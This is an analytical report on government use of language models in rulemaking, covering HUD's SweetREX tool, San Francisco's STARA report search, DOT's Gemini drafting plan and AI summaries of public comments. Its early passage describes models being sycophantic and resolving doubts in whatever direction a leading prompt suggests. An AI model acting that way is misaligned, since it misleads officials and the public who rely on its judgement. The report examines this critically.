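More than a third of good sections would then be on the list. DOGE titled another slide "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", which suggests that it wanted the model to resolve doubts against the regulation.

Language models also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user seems to want. One of FedScoop's sources feared that a model that inferred DOGE's aim from its instructions would recommend more repeals. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that courts can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", though they know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. Even an opinionated official could change her mind after reading a good comment, but a model with the wrong prompt might be unable to question the premise it was given.

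DOGE had asked a leading question like this before. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes how DOGE staff used ChatGPT to assess grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each grant fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, which left no room to mention what else the grant was for.

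Staff could measure the effect by running the same sections through the model twice, asking first for the best case for repeal and then for the best case for keeping the section. If the model's recommendation changed with the question, staff would know not to rely on it. A biased model is less dangerous when its reviewers are sceptical. At HUD, the default pushed reviewers in the same direction as the prompt pushed the model, so reviewers were least likely to correct the model's most common errors.

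### Required, permitted and useful

The first column that HUD's reviewers had to check showed whether a statute required the section. Congress often authorises an agency to make rules on a subject and lets it choose which ones, so many useful rules are not required by statute. DOGE's slides reproduce part of HUD's ethics regulation as an example of the model's input. The regulation generally bars employees from holding a financial interest in housing projects that the department subsidises. The department may add such rules to the government-wide ones but does not have to, though few people would want officials to decide on subsidies for buildings they partly own.

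A statute can also require something useless. The law requires the Federal Reserve to report to Congress every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government stopped making the coins for circulation in 2012, and the Federal Reserve has kept filing the report while asking Congress every year since then to drop the requirement. Reviewers who kept only what statutes require would keep the coin report and might well remove the ethics rule.

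Some of the nine criteria do address usefulness. One is whether a section's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its benefits to the public, "based on a high-level policy consideration". But DOGE's description of the model's inputs lists only the regulation and the text of statutes. Nobody can work out from a statute how much a rule costs landlords or how many tenants it protects. The model would have to guess these facts and then decide how to weigh a landlord's money against a tenant's safety.

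The criteria on legal authority come partly from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The ruling is about whether a statute *permits* a rule, so a section can pass this test and still get a "no" in the column for required sections.

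Even judging whether the law permits a regulation is hard to automate. The Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave an agency some discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Someone then has to judge how much discretion those words leave. The former Labor Department official thought a language model couldn't feasibly do this, because the ruling's list of ways to delegate authority is vague and not meant to be complete.

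That may underestimate newer models, which interpret statutes much better than the 2025 models did. Their answers are still hard to check, because courts have never ruled on most sections of federal regulations, and judges who hear the same case often disagree about the best reading. *Loper Bright* also left in place earlier decisions that had upheld rules under the old approach, and a reader who has only the statute and the regulation would miss them. A model may have learned some of those decisions in training, but a reviewer couldn't assume it had learned the relevant one.

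Reviewing one section per row is also a problem because sections depend on one another. DOGE's instructions give the example of a section that defines a director's role. If the department deletes it, someone has to correct every other section that mentions the director. The spreadsheet has columns for such small corrections. DOGE also advertised that the tool could identify effects on other regulations, but it published no test of that ability.

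### After the January 2026 deadline

The mass repeal does not seem to have happened. DOGE expected an "avalanche" of repeals to reach the White House for review in autumn 2025, but Ascher and Lewis observed that it had yet to appear. Several months after the deadline, FedScoop reported that one of its sources could not tell from the documents or the Federal Register whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD's public inventory of its AI systems doesn't include SweetREX, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about it.

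The administration continued to deregulate by other means. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that its official regulatory plan for 2026 targets 702 rules. This number isn't directly comparable to DOGE's 100,000, because DOGE may have counted small units such as sections, and one rulemaking can repeal many sections. But to reach 100,000, each of the 702 would have to remove more than 140 of DOGE's units on average. It isn't known whether SweetREX helped to choose any of the 702.

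The tool mainly helped produce recommendations and drafts faster. Agencies still had to take each repeal through notice and comment and give reasons that would hold up in court. If a department can list a thousand sections in two weeks but needs a year or more to repeal them lawfully, listing them faster won't make the repeals happen much sooner.

### Finding every report in San Francisco's code

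San Francisco's project began when one city department asked the City Attorney's Office which of its own reporting rules were outdated or duplicated, according to Apolitical's *STARA*. The office was already working with Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), and the two widened the search to the whole city, whose codes and resolutions contain almost 16 million words.

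RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) answers narrower questions than SweetREX did, such as whether a passage requires a written report. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A program first divides a legal code into chunks of about 1,000 words. To each chunk it attaches the headings above it, the legal definitions of the terms in it, and any sentence that begins before the chunk or continues after it. The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed instructions. An optional keyword search reduces the number of chunks, and the model then classifies the remaining ones one at a time and gives its reasons.

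Many provisions are sentence fragments that are hard to understand without the attached text. For example, one item in a federal statute covers "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" when staff and assets move to a new agency. Only the start of the sentence, several lines earlier, states that the President must send Congress a plan covering these savings.

Surani and colleagues tested the system on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists. Recall is the share of the listed items that the system found, and precision is the share of the items it reported that were relevant.

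| Search | Items already known | New items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These results are excellent but less certain than they look. Each precision figure comes from 50 items that the researchers checked by hand, so the true figure for commissions could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Recall was measured only against items on earlier lists. People often compile such lists by keyword, and STARA uses keywords too, so both could have missed the same unusually worded provisions, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't score the city's search for reports separately, so readers have to infer its accuracy from the other three.

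Preparing the text made a large difference. When the researchers gave the model the raw text of federal criminal law with basic instructions, recall was still 99%, but precision was only 58%, so a lawyer would have had to discard about four of every ten results. Even the full system described the crime, its severity and the penalty completely and correctly in only 76% of a sample.

Two city employees searched part of the code for commissions by hand for about two hours. One found 60% of the known ones and the other found 86%. STARA searched all the codes and resolutions in 20 minutes, at a computing cost of 86 cents. This excludes the time people spend checking the results and removing duplicates, but those checks are quick because a lawyer can tell whether a passage creates a commission by reading it. Deciding whether the city needs the commission takes far more work.

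### From the list to the vote

STARA found 528 required reports. The city could change 488 of them by ordinary legislation (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*, 2025). The other 40 were in the city's charter, were tied to voter-approved measures, had recently been removed or were already due for revision. The City Attorney's Office asked departments which of the 488 were obsolete, duplicative or no longer useful. It proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34, and left the other 314 (64%) unchanged.

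Some deletions were easy to justify. For example, the director of public works had to report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard et al., 2025) presents the consultation with departments as an example of the human judgement that such projects need. But the departments that judged the reports also had to write them. They know best how much work a report takes, and they have a reason to conclude that nobody needs it. Residents and journalists who use the reports did not take part in this stage.

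Their interests came up a year later, when the ordinance, by then 362 pages long, reached the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, warned that the official summary omitted some of the changes and said that she and a colleague had trouble working out what parts of the text did. Waldron (2026) reports in *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* that one supervisor, Myrna Melgar, ran the ordinance through Anthropic's Claude to understand it. She supported most of it but thought some changes deserved scrutiny, including one to the city's tracking of whether women are paid the same as men.

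The board postponed its vote by two weeks. In that time it restored several reports, including one on sexual harassment and others that provide data on domestic violence, as Mission Local (2026) reported. It then passed the ordinance by seven votes to four. One of the remaining changes cuts the city's audit of its own surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. This policy decision about how closely to watch the police and other departments passed in the same vote as the provision on newspaper racks. The ordinance eliminates about 140 reports, according to San Francisco Public Press' *City Hall debate*, which also quotes a supervisor's complaint that "everyone but the public" had a chance to weigh in.

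San Francisco's process was much better than HUD's, but it still overloaded the supervisors, who had to decide on the hundreds of reports that STARA had made easy to find. They had no way to decide faster except to ask another model. Opponents wanted to split the ordinance into smaller ones. The city could have put the plainly obsolete reports in one ordinance and the reports that somebody still used in another, so that supervisors could spend their time on the second.

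The city handled its commissions more cautiously. STARA's list of commissions informed a task force that voters had created to streamline city government. Critics accused the task force of exceeding its mandate, and the Board of Supervisors declined to pursue its initial report. In May 2026 the board voted 6–4 to cut 43 commissions, according to SFist's *SF supervisors vote to cut 43 city commissions* (2026).

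RegLab has since searched 500 million words of law from all 50 states. A few months earlier, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) had pointed out that STARA's published accuracy came from single legal codes and that nobody had assessed it on a survey of all the states. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes some early results. Maryland agencies identified 20% of their reports as candidates for elimination or merger, and in July 2026 New York's governor ordered state agencies to review outdated requirements.

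The same project also collected evidence on what reports cost and how often they were viewed, which a search of the law can't provide. One report took 3,500 hours of staff time and cost more than $870,000, while others took a few hours and had thousands of views. RegLab has drafted a model statute under which governments would track such costs and benefits, and reporting requirements would expire automatically. Deletion would then be the default, as it was at HUD, but a legislature would first have to pass the statute.

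## Drafting new regulations with language models

HUD and San Francisco used language models to pick out old rules for removal. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has planned to use one to write new rules, on subjects including aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six employees.

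### Twenty minutes for a draft

In December 2025, more than 100 DOT employees watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. One employee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency uses to present a proposed rule to the public. However, one employee remembered that the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, where the government collects its rules.

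A notice usually contains a preamble, which explains the proposal, and the proposed text of the rule. A notice can be lawful without the exact text if it describes the issues. But companies have to obey the text, and they will search it for loopholes. To turn "brakes must work in the rain" into a rule, someone has to choose a speed, a stopping distance and a depth of water.

At a meeting in January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that drafting a rule with Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

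Even if DOT met that target, it would speed up only the first stage. For a significant rule, the two White House reviews, the comment period and the wait before the rule takes effect can add another 240 days, not counting the time staff need to read the comments and revise the rule.

Still, drafting a complex rule can take months or years, and people may die in the meantime in accidents the rule would have prevented. If a rail rule would save 20 lives a year, finishing a rough version two years early would save 40, so "good enough" can be a sensible standard for a rule like that. But DOT would have to go through notice and comment again to improve the rule, and if a court struck down the rough version, the department could lose more time than it had saved.

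Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, is sceptical of DOT's plan but sees why agencies want help. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), he points out that the next administration may have a lot of work and fewer people to do it.

Several employees left the demonstration worried that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. They said that rule writers need to know the subject as well as the statutes, existing regulations and court decisions. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at DOT, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The presenter seemed unconcerned about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, because staff would correct them. Since President Trump returned to office, however, DOT has lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000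 staff, including more than 100 attorneys.

DOT had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to an employee briefed on the matter, but had not published it when ProPublica's report appeared. Outsiders can't easily tell whether DOT has published it since, because agencies don't reveal which rules they wrote with AI. Most of the other uses that became public in 2026 are less ambitious. Several agencies use or test AI mainly to handle public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft the documents. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear", but two of the administration's own technology officials doubted this, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing.

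### The United Arab Emirates' plan

At DOT's demonstration, a person chose the rule's topic. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a system that would also suggest which laws to change. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to link federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would use large amounts of data to track the laws' effects and regularly propose amendments. The government expected the system to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

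The 70% was the government's forecast when it approved the office. Evidence of success would be a list of the amendments that the system proposed and the government adopted, with the measured effect of each.

The effects of a regulation would be difficult to measure. A database can show that tenants brought fewer court cases after a change in tenancy law, but the drop may be due to higher court fees introduced in the same year. Someone also has to decide whether fewer cases are an improvement, since tenants may have fewer disputes or may have given up on the courts. If a system that drafts regulations used the number of cases as a proxy for fairness, it might propose rules that make suing harder.

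### How good the drafts are

Romanian bills come with a memorandum that gives the reasons for them, much as a preamble does for a US regulation. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 bills and asked them to write the most likely memorandum for each. Each model wrote five memoranda per bill. Another language model then compared these with the official memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

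| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The scores are less impressive than they look. The judging model never gave less than 3, so 4.63 is about four-fifths of the way up the range it used. It also tended to score longer answers higher, and the three leading models wrote about two to three times as much as the others. An automatic check that takes less compute, measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, was essentially unrelated to the judge's scores.

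Every model was weakest, or joint weakest, on facts. Claude Haiku produced the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates. A busy official could easily miss such errors in an otherwise competent memorandum. The models did best on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, and worst on politically unusual ones, including a bill that set aside money for one religious institution. The reasons for such a bill may lie in negotiations that the models have no information about.

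The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but that wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. The models had to infer the official reasons from the bill's contents, so a high score means that a model can write a convincing explanation of a decision without information about why anyone made it.

When a language model lacks a fact, it can flag the gap or make something up, and invented facts accumulate in a long document. Suppose a preamble depends on 200 facts and the model can correctly supply 190. If it made up an answer for 60% of the remaining ten, the preamble would contain about six false statements. At a rate of 5%, it would usually contain none. An agency can reduce the number of guesses by giving the model the relevant documents, but the model can still leave out important facts even if it never invents any.

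### What US courts require

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on what this means, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, was about DOT. The department had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, to protect people who don't fasten their belts. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981 the department decided that the requirement might therefore do little good, and rescinded it. The Supreme Court ruled against the department in 1983, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags.

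Under the Court's test, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or overlooked an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be the product of expertise. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that rules drafted by a language model may be particularly prone to these faults.

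Omissions are the errors that proofreading is least likely to catch. A model could have written a fluent and accurate account of why detachable belts wouldn't work, and a lawyer could have confirmed every sentence without noticing that the account never mentioned requiring airbags.

Judges look for these gaps in the preamble. The Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, explain that preambles have become very long because courts use them to judge an agency's reasons. According to one employee, the presenter at DOT's demonstration dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". A court might use that text to decide whether to uphold a rule.

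Another requirement comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute the Supreme Court ruled on twice in the 1940s. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so the agency's lawyers can't save a rule by offering a better reason later. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes this as a duty to give the true reasons for an action.

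A language model makes it easier to satisfy the *Chenery* rule without giving the true reasons for a decision. Suppose an official decides to relax the limits on lorry drivers' hours as a favour to a haulage company, and then has a model write a preamble about road-safety research. Because the department publishes the preamble with the rule, a court would not reject the reasons as too late, even though they were invented after the decision. Officials could always have asked a lawyer to do this, but the lawyer would have known about it and might have objected.

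Under the presumption of regularity, courts ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about its procedure, evidence and reasons, and they seldom investigate whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, notes that this presumption has come under scrutiny in recent years, as courts have questioned the federal government's explanations.

### When nobody knows who wrote the rule

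Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that undisclosed drafting by AI undermines the case for the presumption of regularity, under which courts presume that an agency followed proper procedure. Her paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A challenger can't contest a rule over improper use of AI without knowing that the agency used it. Agencies don't admit to using AI in particular rulemakings, and readers may not be able to recognise AI-written text. If courts also apply the presumption, the challenger has little chance of finding out.

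The public has never known exactly who writes a regulation. In *Regulatory Body Shops* (2023), Dooling and Rachel Potter found that contractors help agencies with nearly every part of rulemaking, including writing the text of rules. One agency employee said contractors did everything "up to pushing the big red policymaking button". Dooling and Potter warned that relying on contractors in this way could weaken agencies' reasoning and even break the law, but acknowledged that some agencies lack the staff to manage without them.

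Dooling now argues that such secrecy may have been acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. She thinks contractors had already weakened that assumption and AI undermines it completely. Her claim about AI seems too strong, since an official who checks every line of a model's draft has as much control as one who supervises a contractor. But hiring a contractor leaves a contract, invoices and people who could be questioned about the work, while an employee can paste in a chatbot's paragraph without leaving any sign of it in the public file.

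Who wrote a rule matters even when its reasoning is sound, because someone has to be responsible for the choices in it. Suppose a model drafts a rule that sets how much delay to passengers is acceptable to prevent one injury, and no official notices this choice. The rule might be reasonable, but nobody answerable to voters would have chosen that tradeoff. A judge can find a contradiction or a false citation without knowing who wrote the text, but as models make fewer of these errors, judges will have fewer clues that a model wrote it.

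Ascher thinks there are reasonable arguments that an agency can't meet its legal duties by merely proofreading a language model's output, but acknowledges that no court has tested these arguments. Courts have said of older computer models that responsibility for a policy decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer".

### Efforts to force disclosure

A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. An inventory can list a drafting tool without identifying the rules drafted with it. Inventories can also be incomplete, as when HUD's omitted SweetREX. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that lawyers who follow environmental agencies have had trouble finding out how and why those agencies use AI.

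*Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a public comment in which Ascher's organisation asked whether the Office of Personnel Management had used AI to prepare a proposed rule about federal employees. If so, the organisation wanted to know which product staff had used, what prompts they had entered, what output they got and how they had checked it. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the important facts behind a proposal and explain the assumptions in their computer models. Ascher admits that these duties may not cover every use of AI. But an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure, whereas it could ignore a letter.

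Student Defense, a legal organisation that represents students' interests, has also sued for records. It filed two suits against the Department of Education in September and October 2025 over the department's alleged use of AI on public comments (Student Defense, *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*). According to Student Defense (2026), it sued again in June 2026 because the department had not answered requests from February about AI in its rulemaking, although the law gives agencies 20 business days to respond.

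In October 2025, Democracy Forward sued four agencies for records about the use of AI to dismantle regulations. The suit was still unresolved in May 2026, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026). Records that arrive this slowly may be useful to historians and some litigants, but they come too late for anyone to cite in comments on a proposed rule.

Skerry wrote for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Since agencies use it anyway, the group wants a clear label on every document that AI wrote wholly or partly. This rule would be simple to apply, but if agencies used AI to correct the grammar of everything they published, readers would soon learn very little from the label.

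Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, suggest disclosing more as the model's role grows. Their five principles for policymakers are:

- **Control.** People decide what to use the model for and remain able to do the work without it.
- **Rigour.** They treat what it produces as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
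- **Accountability.** A named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- **Fairness.** They look for groups and views that the model's training data underrepresents, and consult other sources about them.
- **Transparency.** They state where and how they used the model, in more detail if it affected the substance than if it only improved the wording.

Fourie and colleagues followed their own advice. They disclose in a note at the end of the paper that a model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final editing.

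In a regulation, though, a small change in wording can change what the rule requires. If a model changes "the operator should inspect the valve each year" to "the operator must inspect the valve each year", it creates a legal duty. To catch such changes, an agency could have a lawyer compare the rule's text before and after any AI edit, using a program that lists every changed word.

An agency has little reason to follow these principles if it expects disclosure to help its opponents in court. Congress could make staying silent riskier than disclosing by requiring disclosure and letting courts send back a rule when an agency has hidden a substantial use of AI.

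### When checking costs as much as doing the work

In *Some First Principles*, Ascher proposes that agencies supervise language models much as they supervise junior employees. Agencies already manage the mistakes of junior staff by giving clear instructions and reviewing the work. He adds that an agency shouldn't use a model's output unless verifying it would take noticeably less effort than doing the analysis without the model.

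His example is whether a draft rule is consistent with court decisions. A lawyer can check a model's answer about one particular decision by reading that decision. To check an answer that the rule is consistent with *all* relevant decisions, the lawyer would have to find them all, which is most of the original task.

Suppose an experienced lawyer needs 40 hours to research and write a preamble with 200 citations. If a model drafts one in minutes, checking its citations at six minutes each takes the lawyer 20 hours. The lawyer also has to find out whether the draft leaves out an important study or an obvious alternative, as DOT did with airbags. If that takes another 25 hours, the total is 45, and writing the preamble without the model would have been quicker.

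Skerry goes further, saying that checking a model's work, including for omissions, would probably take longer than having experts do the work from the start. She gives no measurements, and the difference surely varies with the task. An agency could measure it by having some staff prepare a few sections with a model and others prepare the same sections without one, recording the hours, and having a third group look for errors. If DOT had done this before its demonstration, it could have reported how much time Gemini saved once checking was included.

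Ascher also wants agencies to generate only as much text as their staff can properly review. At 20 minutes a draft, one person could produce 24 proposed rules in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer needed two weeks to check each one, checking that day's drafts would take 48 weeks. An agency "flooding the zone" would then either have a long queue of drafts or check them very little.

His advice on prompting takes less work to follow. Staff should ask for objections before the model reaches a conclusion and avoid leading questions. Reviewers should see the prompts along with the output, so they can notice if a colleague asked only for arguments in favour of the rule. He also suggests asking the same question several times, because differing answers are a sign of uncertainty. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, since it may make the same mistake every time.

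Ascher acknowledges that automation bias could defeat all of this. A lawyer who has found no errors in the first 150 citations will probably read the last 50 less carefully. An agency could measure this by planting a few errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers find. Ascher also quotes Dooling's warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". People often discover while writing a rule that it won't work, and someone who starts with a finished draft may miss that chance.

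### Delegation within limits

Caputo is more hopeful about delegating decisions to AI. He points out that legislatures already give power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Administrative law lets courts supervise these agencies without becoming experts. A judge who cannot tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice.

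Caputo thinks similar limits could work for AI. People would delegate specific tasks, with a clearly stated goal, and keep the most important decisions for themselves. The system would have to give reasons and take the public's views into account. Caputo's paper is about using AI to govern AI, and one of his examples is a threshold for deciding when a company must test a new model thoroughly. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable person might still make the final decision.

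DOT could try something similar with brakes. Officials could publicly set a limit of $500 on the amount added to the price of a lorry, then ask a model for the shortest stopping distance achievable within that limit. The model would have to present its evidence and the alternatives it rejected. This is a narrower task than writing a rule from a few keywords, and an engineer could test the answer on a track.

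The duty to give reasons may restrain a model less than it restrains an official. Officials have to find evidence and write an argument, and if they can't, they may reconsider their decision. A model can produce a plausible argument for almost any decision in seconds. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to look inside AI systems or monitor their reasoning to understand their decisions better than anyone can understand an official's. If that worked reliably, it would answer much of this objection, but it would not reveal why an official chose to adopt the model's proposal.

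Caputo argued in a 2026 essay that AI could improve how bureaucracies gather information, reason and decide. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, James Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, replies that the main constraint on government may be incentives rather than information. Officials often settle a policy outside the formal process that justifies it to the public. If AI makes that process easier but leaves officials' incentives unchanged, Broughel expects agencies to produce better justifications without making better decisions.

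DOT's plan, as ProPublica reported it, fits this prediction well. Zerzan set his targets in minutes and days, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that employees would be rewarded for discovering that a rule was a bad idea. Broughel's argument still allows for AI to improve some decisions. An official who wants to know whether a rule will work can use a model to look for objections, and may change her mind.

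An outsider with access to the agency's evidence could try to distinguish the two kinds of use by asking a model to defend the opposite decision from the same evidence. If that defense were just as convincing, the original preamble would give little reason to think the agency had chosen well. If the model had to ignore several studies to make the opposite case, the agency's decision would look better founded.

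In a note published with Broughel's reply, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and suggests that AI could help create them. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly, much as a San Francisco supervisor used Claude to read the city's 362-page ordinance. They would need to see an agency's data and the alternatives it rejected, not just a polished preamble, and someone with the power to stop a bad rule would have to act on what they found. Caputo agrees with Broughel that this will probably require legal reforms.

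## Public comments and machine feedback on proposed rules

An agency can use a language model to sort and summarise public comments on a proposed rule, though this can lose an argument that somebody made. It can also ask a model to criticise the proposal itself, before publication or during the comment period, but the model can overwhelm the drafters with arguments that nobody affected by the rule would make.

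### Sorting what people sent

Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). The early figure is rough because agencies joined the site gradually. A few rules that provoke organised campaigns account for much of the volume, and such campaigns are becoming more common.

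Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings by subject, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive. Software now does some of this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The Department of Transportation's plans describe AI agents that categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been less specific. When the agency was hurrying to repeal several climate rules, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that it might use AI to help read and answer comments on "certain rulemakings and other agency actions".

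Labels such as "support" and "oppose" are of limited use because agencies are not allowed to decide by counting votes. They can also omit the most useful part of a comment. Suppose a hospital supports a new reporting rule but points out that the deadline falls two days before laboratories can return the results. A tool could correctly label this comment "support", but an official who saw only the label would miss the problem with the deadline.

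Sorting by topic is more helpful, since the agency can then send each comment to someone who knows the subject. But an argument the agency never thought of may not fit any of its categories. Officials could also use sorting to exclude views they dislike. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned in Government Executive that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

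### One missed argument

In 2015 the Supreme Court said that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments" (quoted in Federal Register, 2021). Broadly, a comment is significant if accepting its point would require changing the rule.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a sorting tool is safe. If an agency receives 100,000 comments, most of them copies of a few form letters, a tool that puts 5,000 of those copies in the wrong category is 95% accurate. Staff still have every argument, because thousands of other copies are in the right place. A tool that makes only one mistake is 99.999% accurate, but if it loses an engineer's letter explaining that the sensor required by the rule stops working below −20°C, a court might strike down the rule because of that mistake.

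The risk grows with the number of arguments. If 50 significant arguments each appear in only one comment, and a tool has an independent 99% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches them all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The agency would have roughly a 40% chance of missing at least one.

Form letters that share most of their wording are fairly easy to handle, because an ordinary program can group them. But a supporter may add a new fact to a standard letter, and staff will miss it if they read only one letter from each group. Language models also make it easy to write thousands of letters that make the same point in different words. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. She also worries that commenters' models will produce repetitive text that agencies'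 models then summarise badly.

### Ascher's tests for a summary

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher says it is unclear whether agencies should use models to review large sets of comments at all. Because checking that a summary is complete can take as long as reading the comments, he suggests two ways to estimate how good a model's summaries are.

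One way to test a model's summaries of public comments is to rerun past rulemakings. The agency gives the model the old comments and compares its summary with the analysis that staff made at the time. Much of that analysis is already available in the published rule, which contains the agency's responses to the comments. The agency should use rules that it finished after the model's training ended, so that the model can't have read the responses. Staff may also have missed arguments, so they should check any argument that only the model found before counting it as a mistake.

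The other test uses the comments on the new proposal. Staff pick comments they consider significant and check whether the model's summary covers them. If they pick 30 and the summary covers them all, that is encouraging, but a model that misses 10% of significant comments would still pass about 4% of the time. Staff are also likely to pick well-argued letters from organisations they know, which are probably the easiest for a model to recognise. A random sample would avoid this bias but might include no significant comments. If one comment in 1,000 makes a significant argument that appears nowhere else, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one.

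The 12 minutes SweetREX is estimated to need for 100,000 comments would leave no time for either test. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that rules may also be better when officials read the comments themselves.

Official advice on handling public comments may take some time. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends better procedures to other agencies, is studying how they receive, analyse and answer comments. The project covers their use of contractors and AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October 2026 the Conference asked the public for views by 28 December, a deadline listed in PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). Its members are due to take up recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, by which time agencies will have had years to develop their own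 practices.

### Linking comments to provisions

To judge a model's own criticism of a proposal, researchers need something to compare it with. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used the comments that people had sent. They collected 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies, covering 2016 to 2026, and linked them in five steps:

1. GPT-5-mini splits each rule into provisions. A provision is a single duty, permission, prohibition, condition or exception, and the prompts come from Leahey's work on counting obligations.
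2. A program groups comments with nearly identical wording, so a campaign of 98,000 letters counts once.
3. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads a representative comment from each group and lists its claims, which are specific statements about what the rule does or should do.
4. A program represents the meaning of each provision and claim as a list of numbers, and picks out pairs whose lists are similar.
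5. A small model trained for the purpose reads each pair and scores how well it matches. GPT-5-mini makes the final decision on every pair that scores above 0.2.

The method produced about a million links between claims and proposed provisions. It also links comments to the agency's responses and to the final text.

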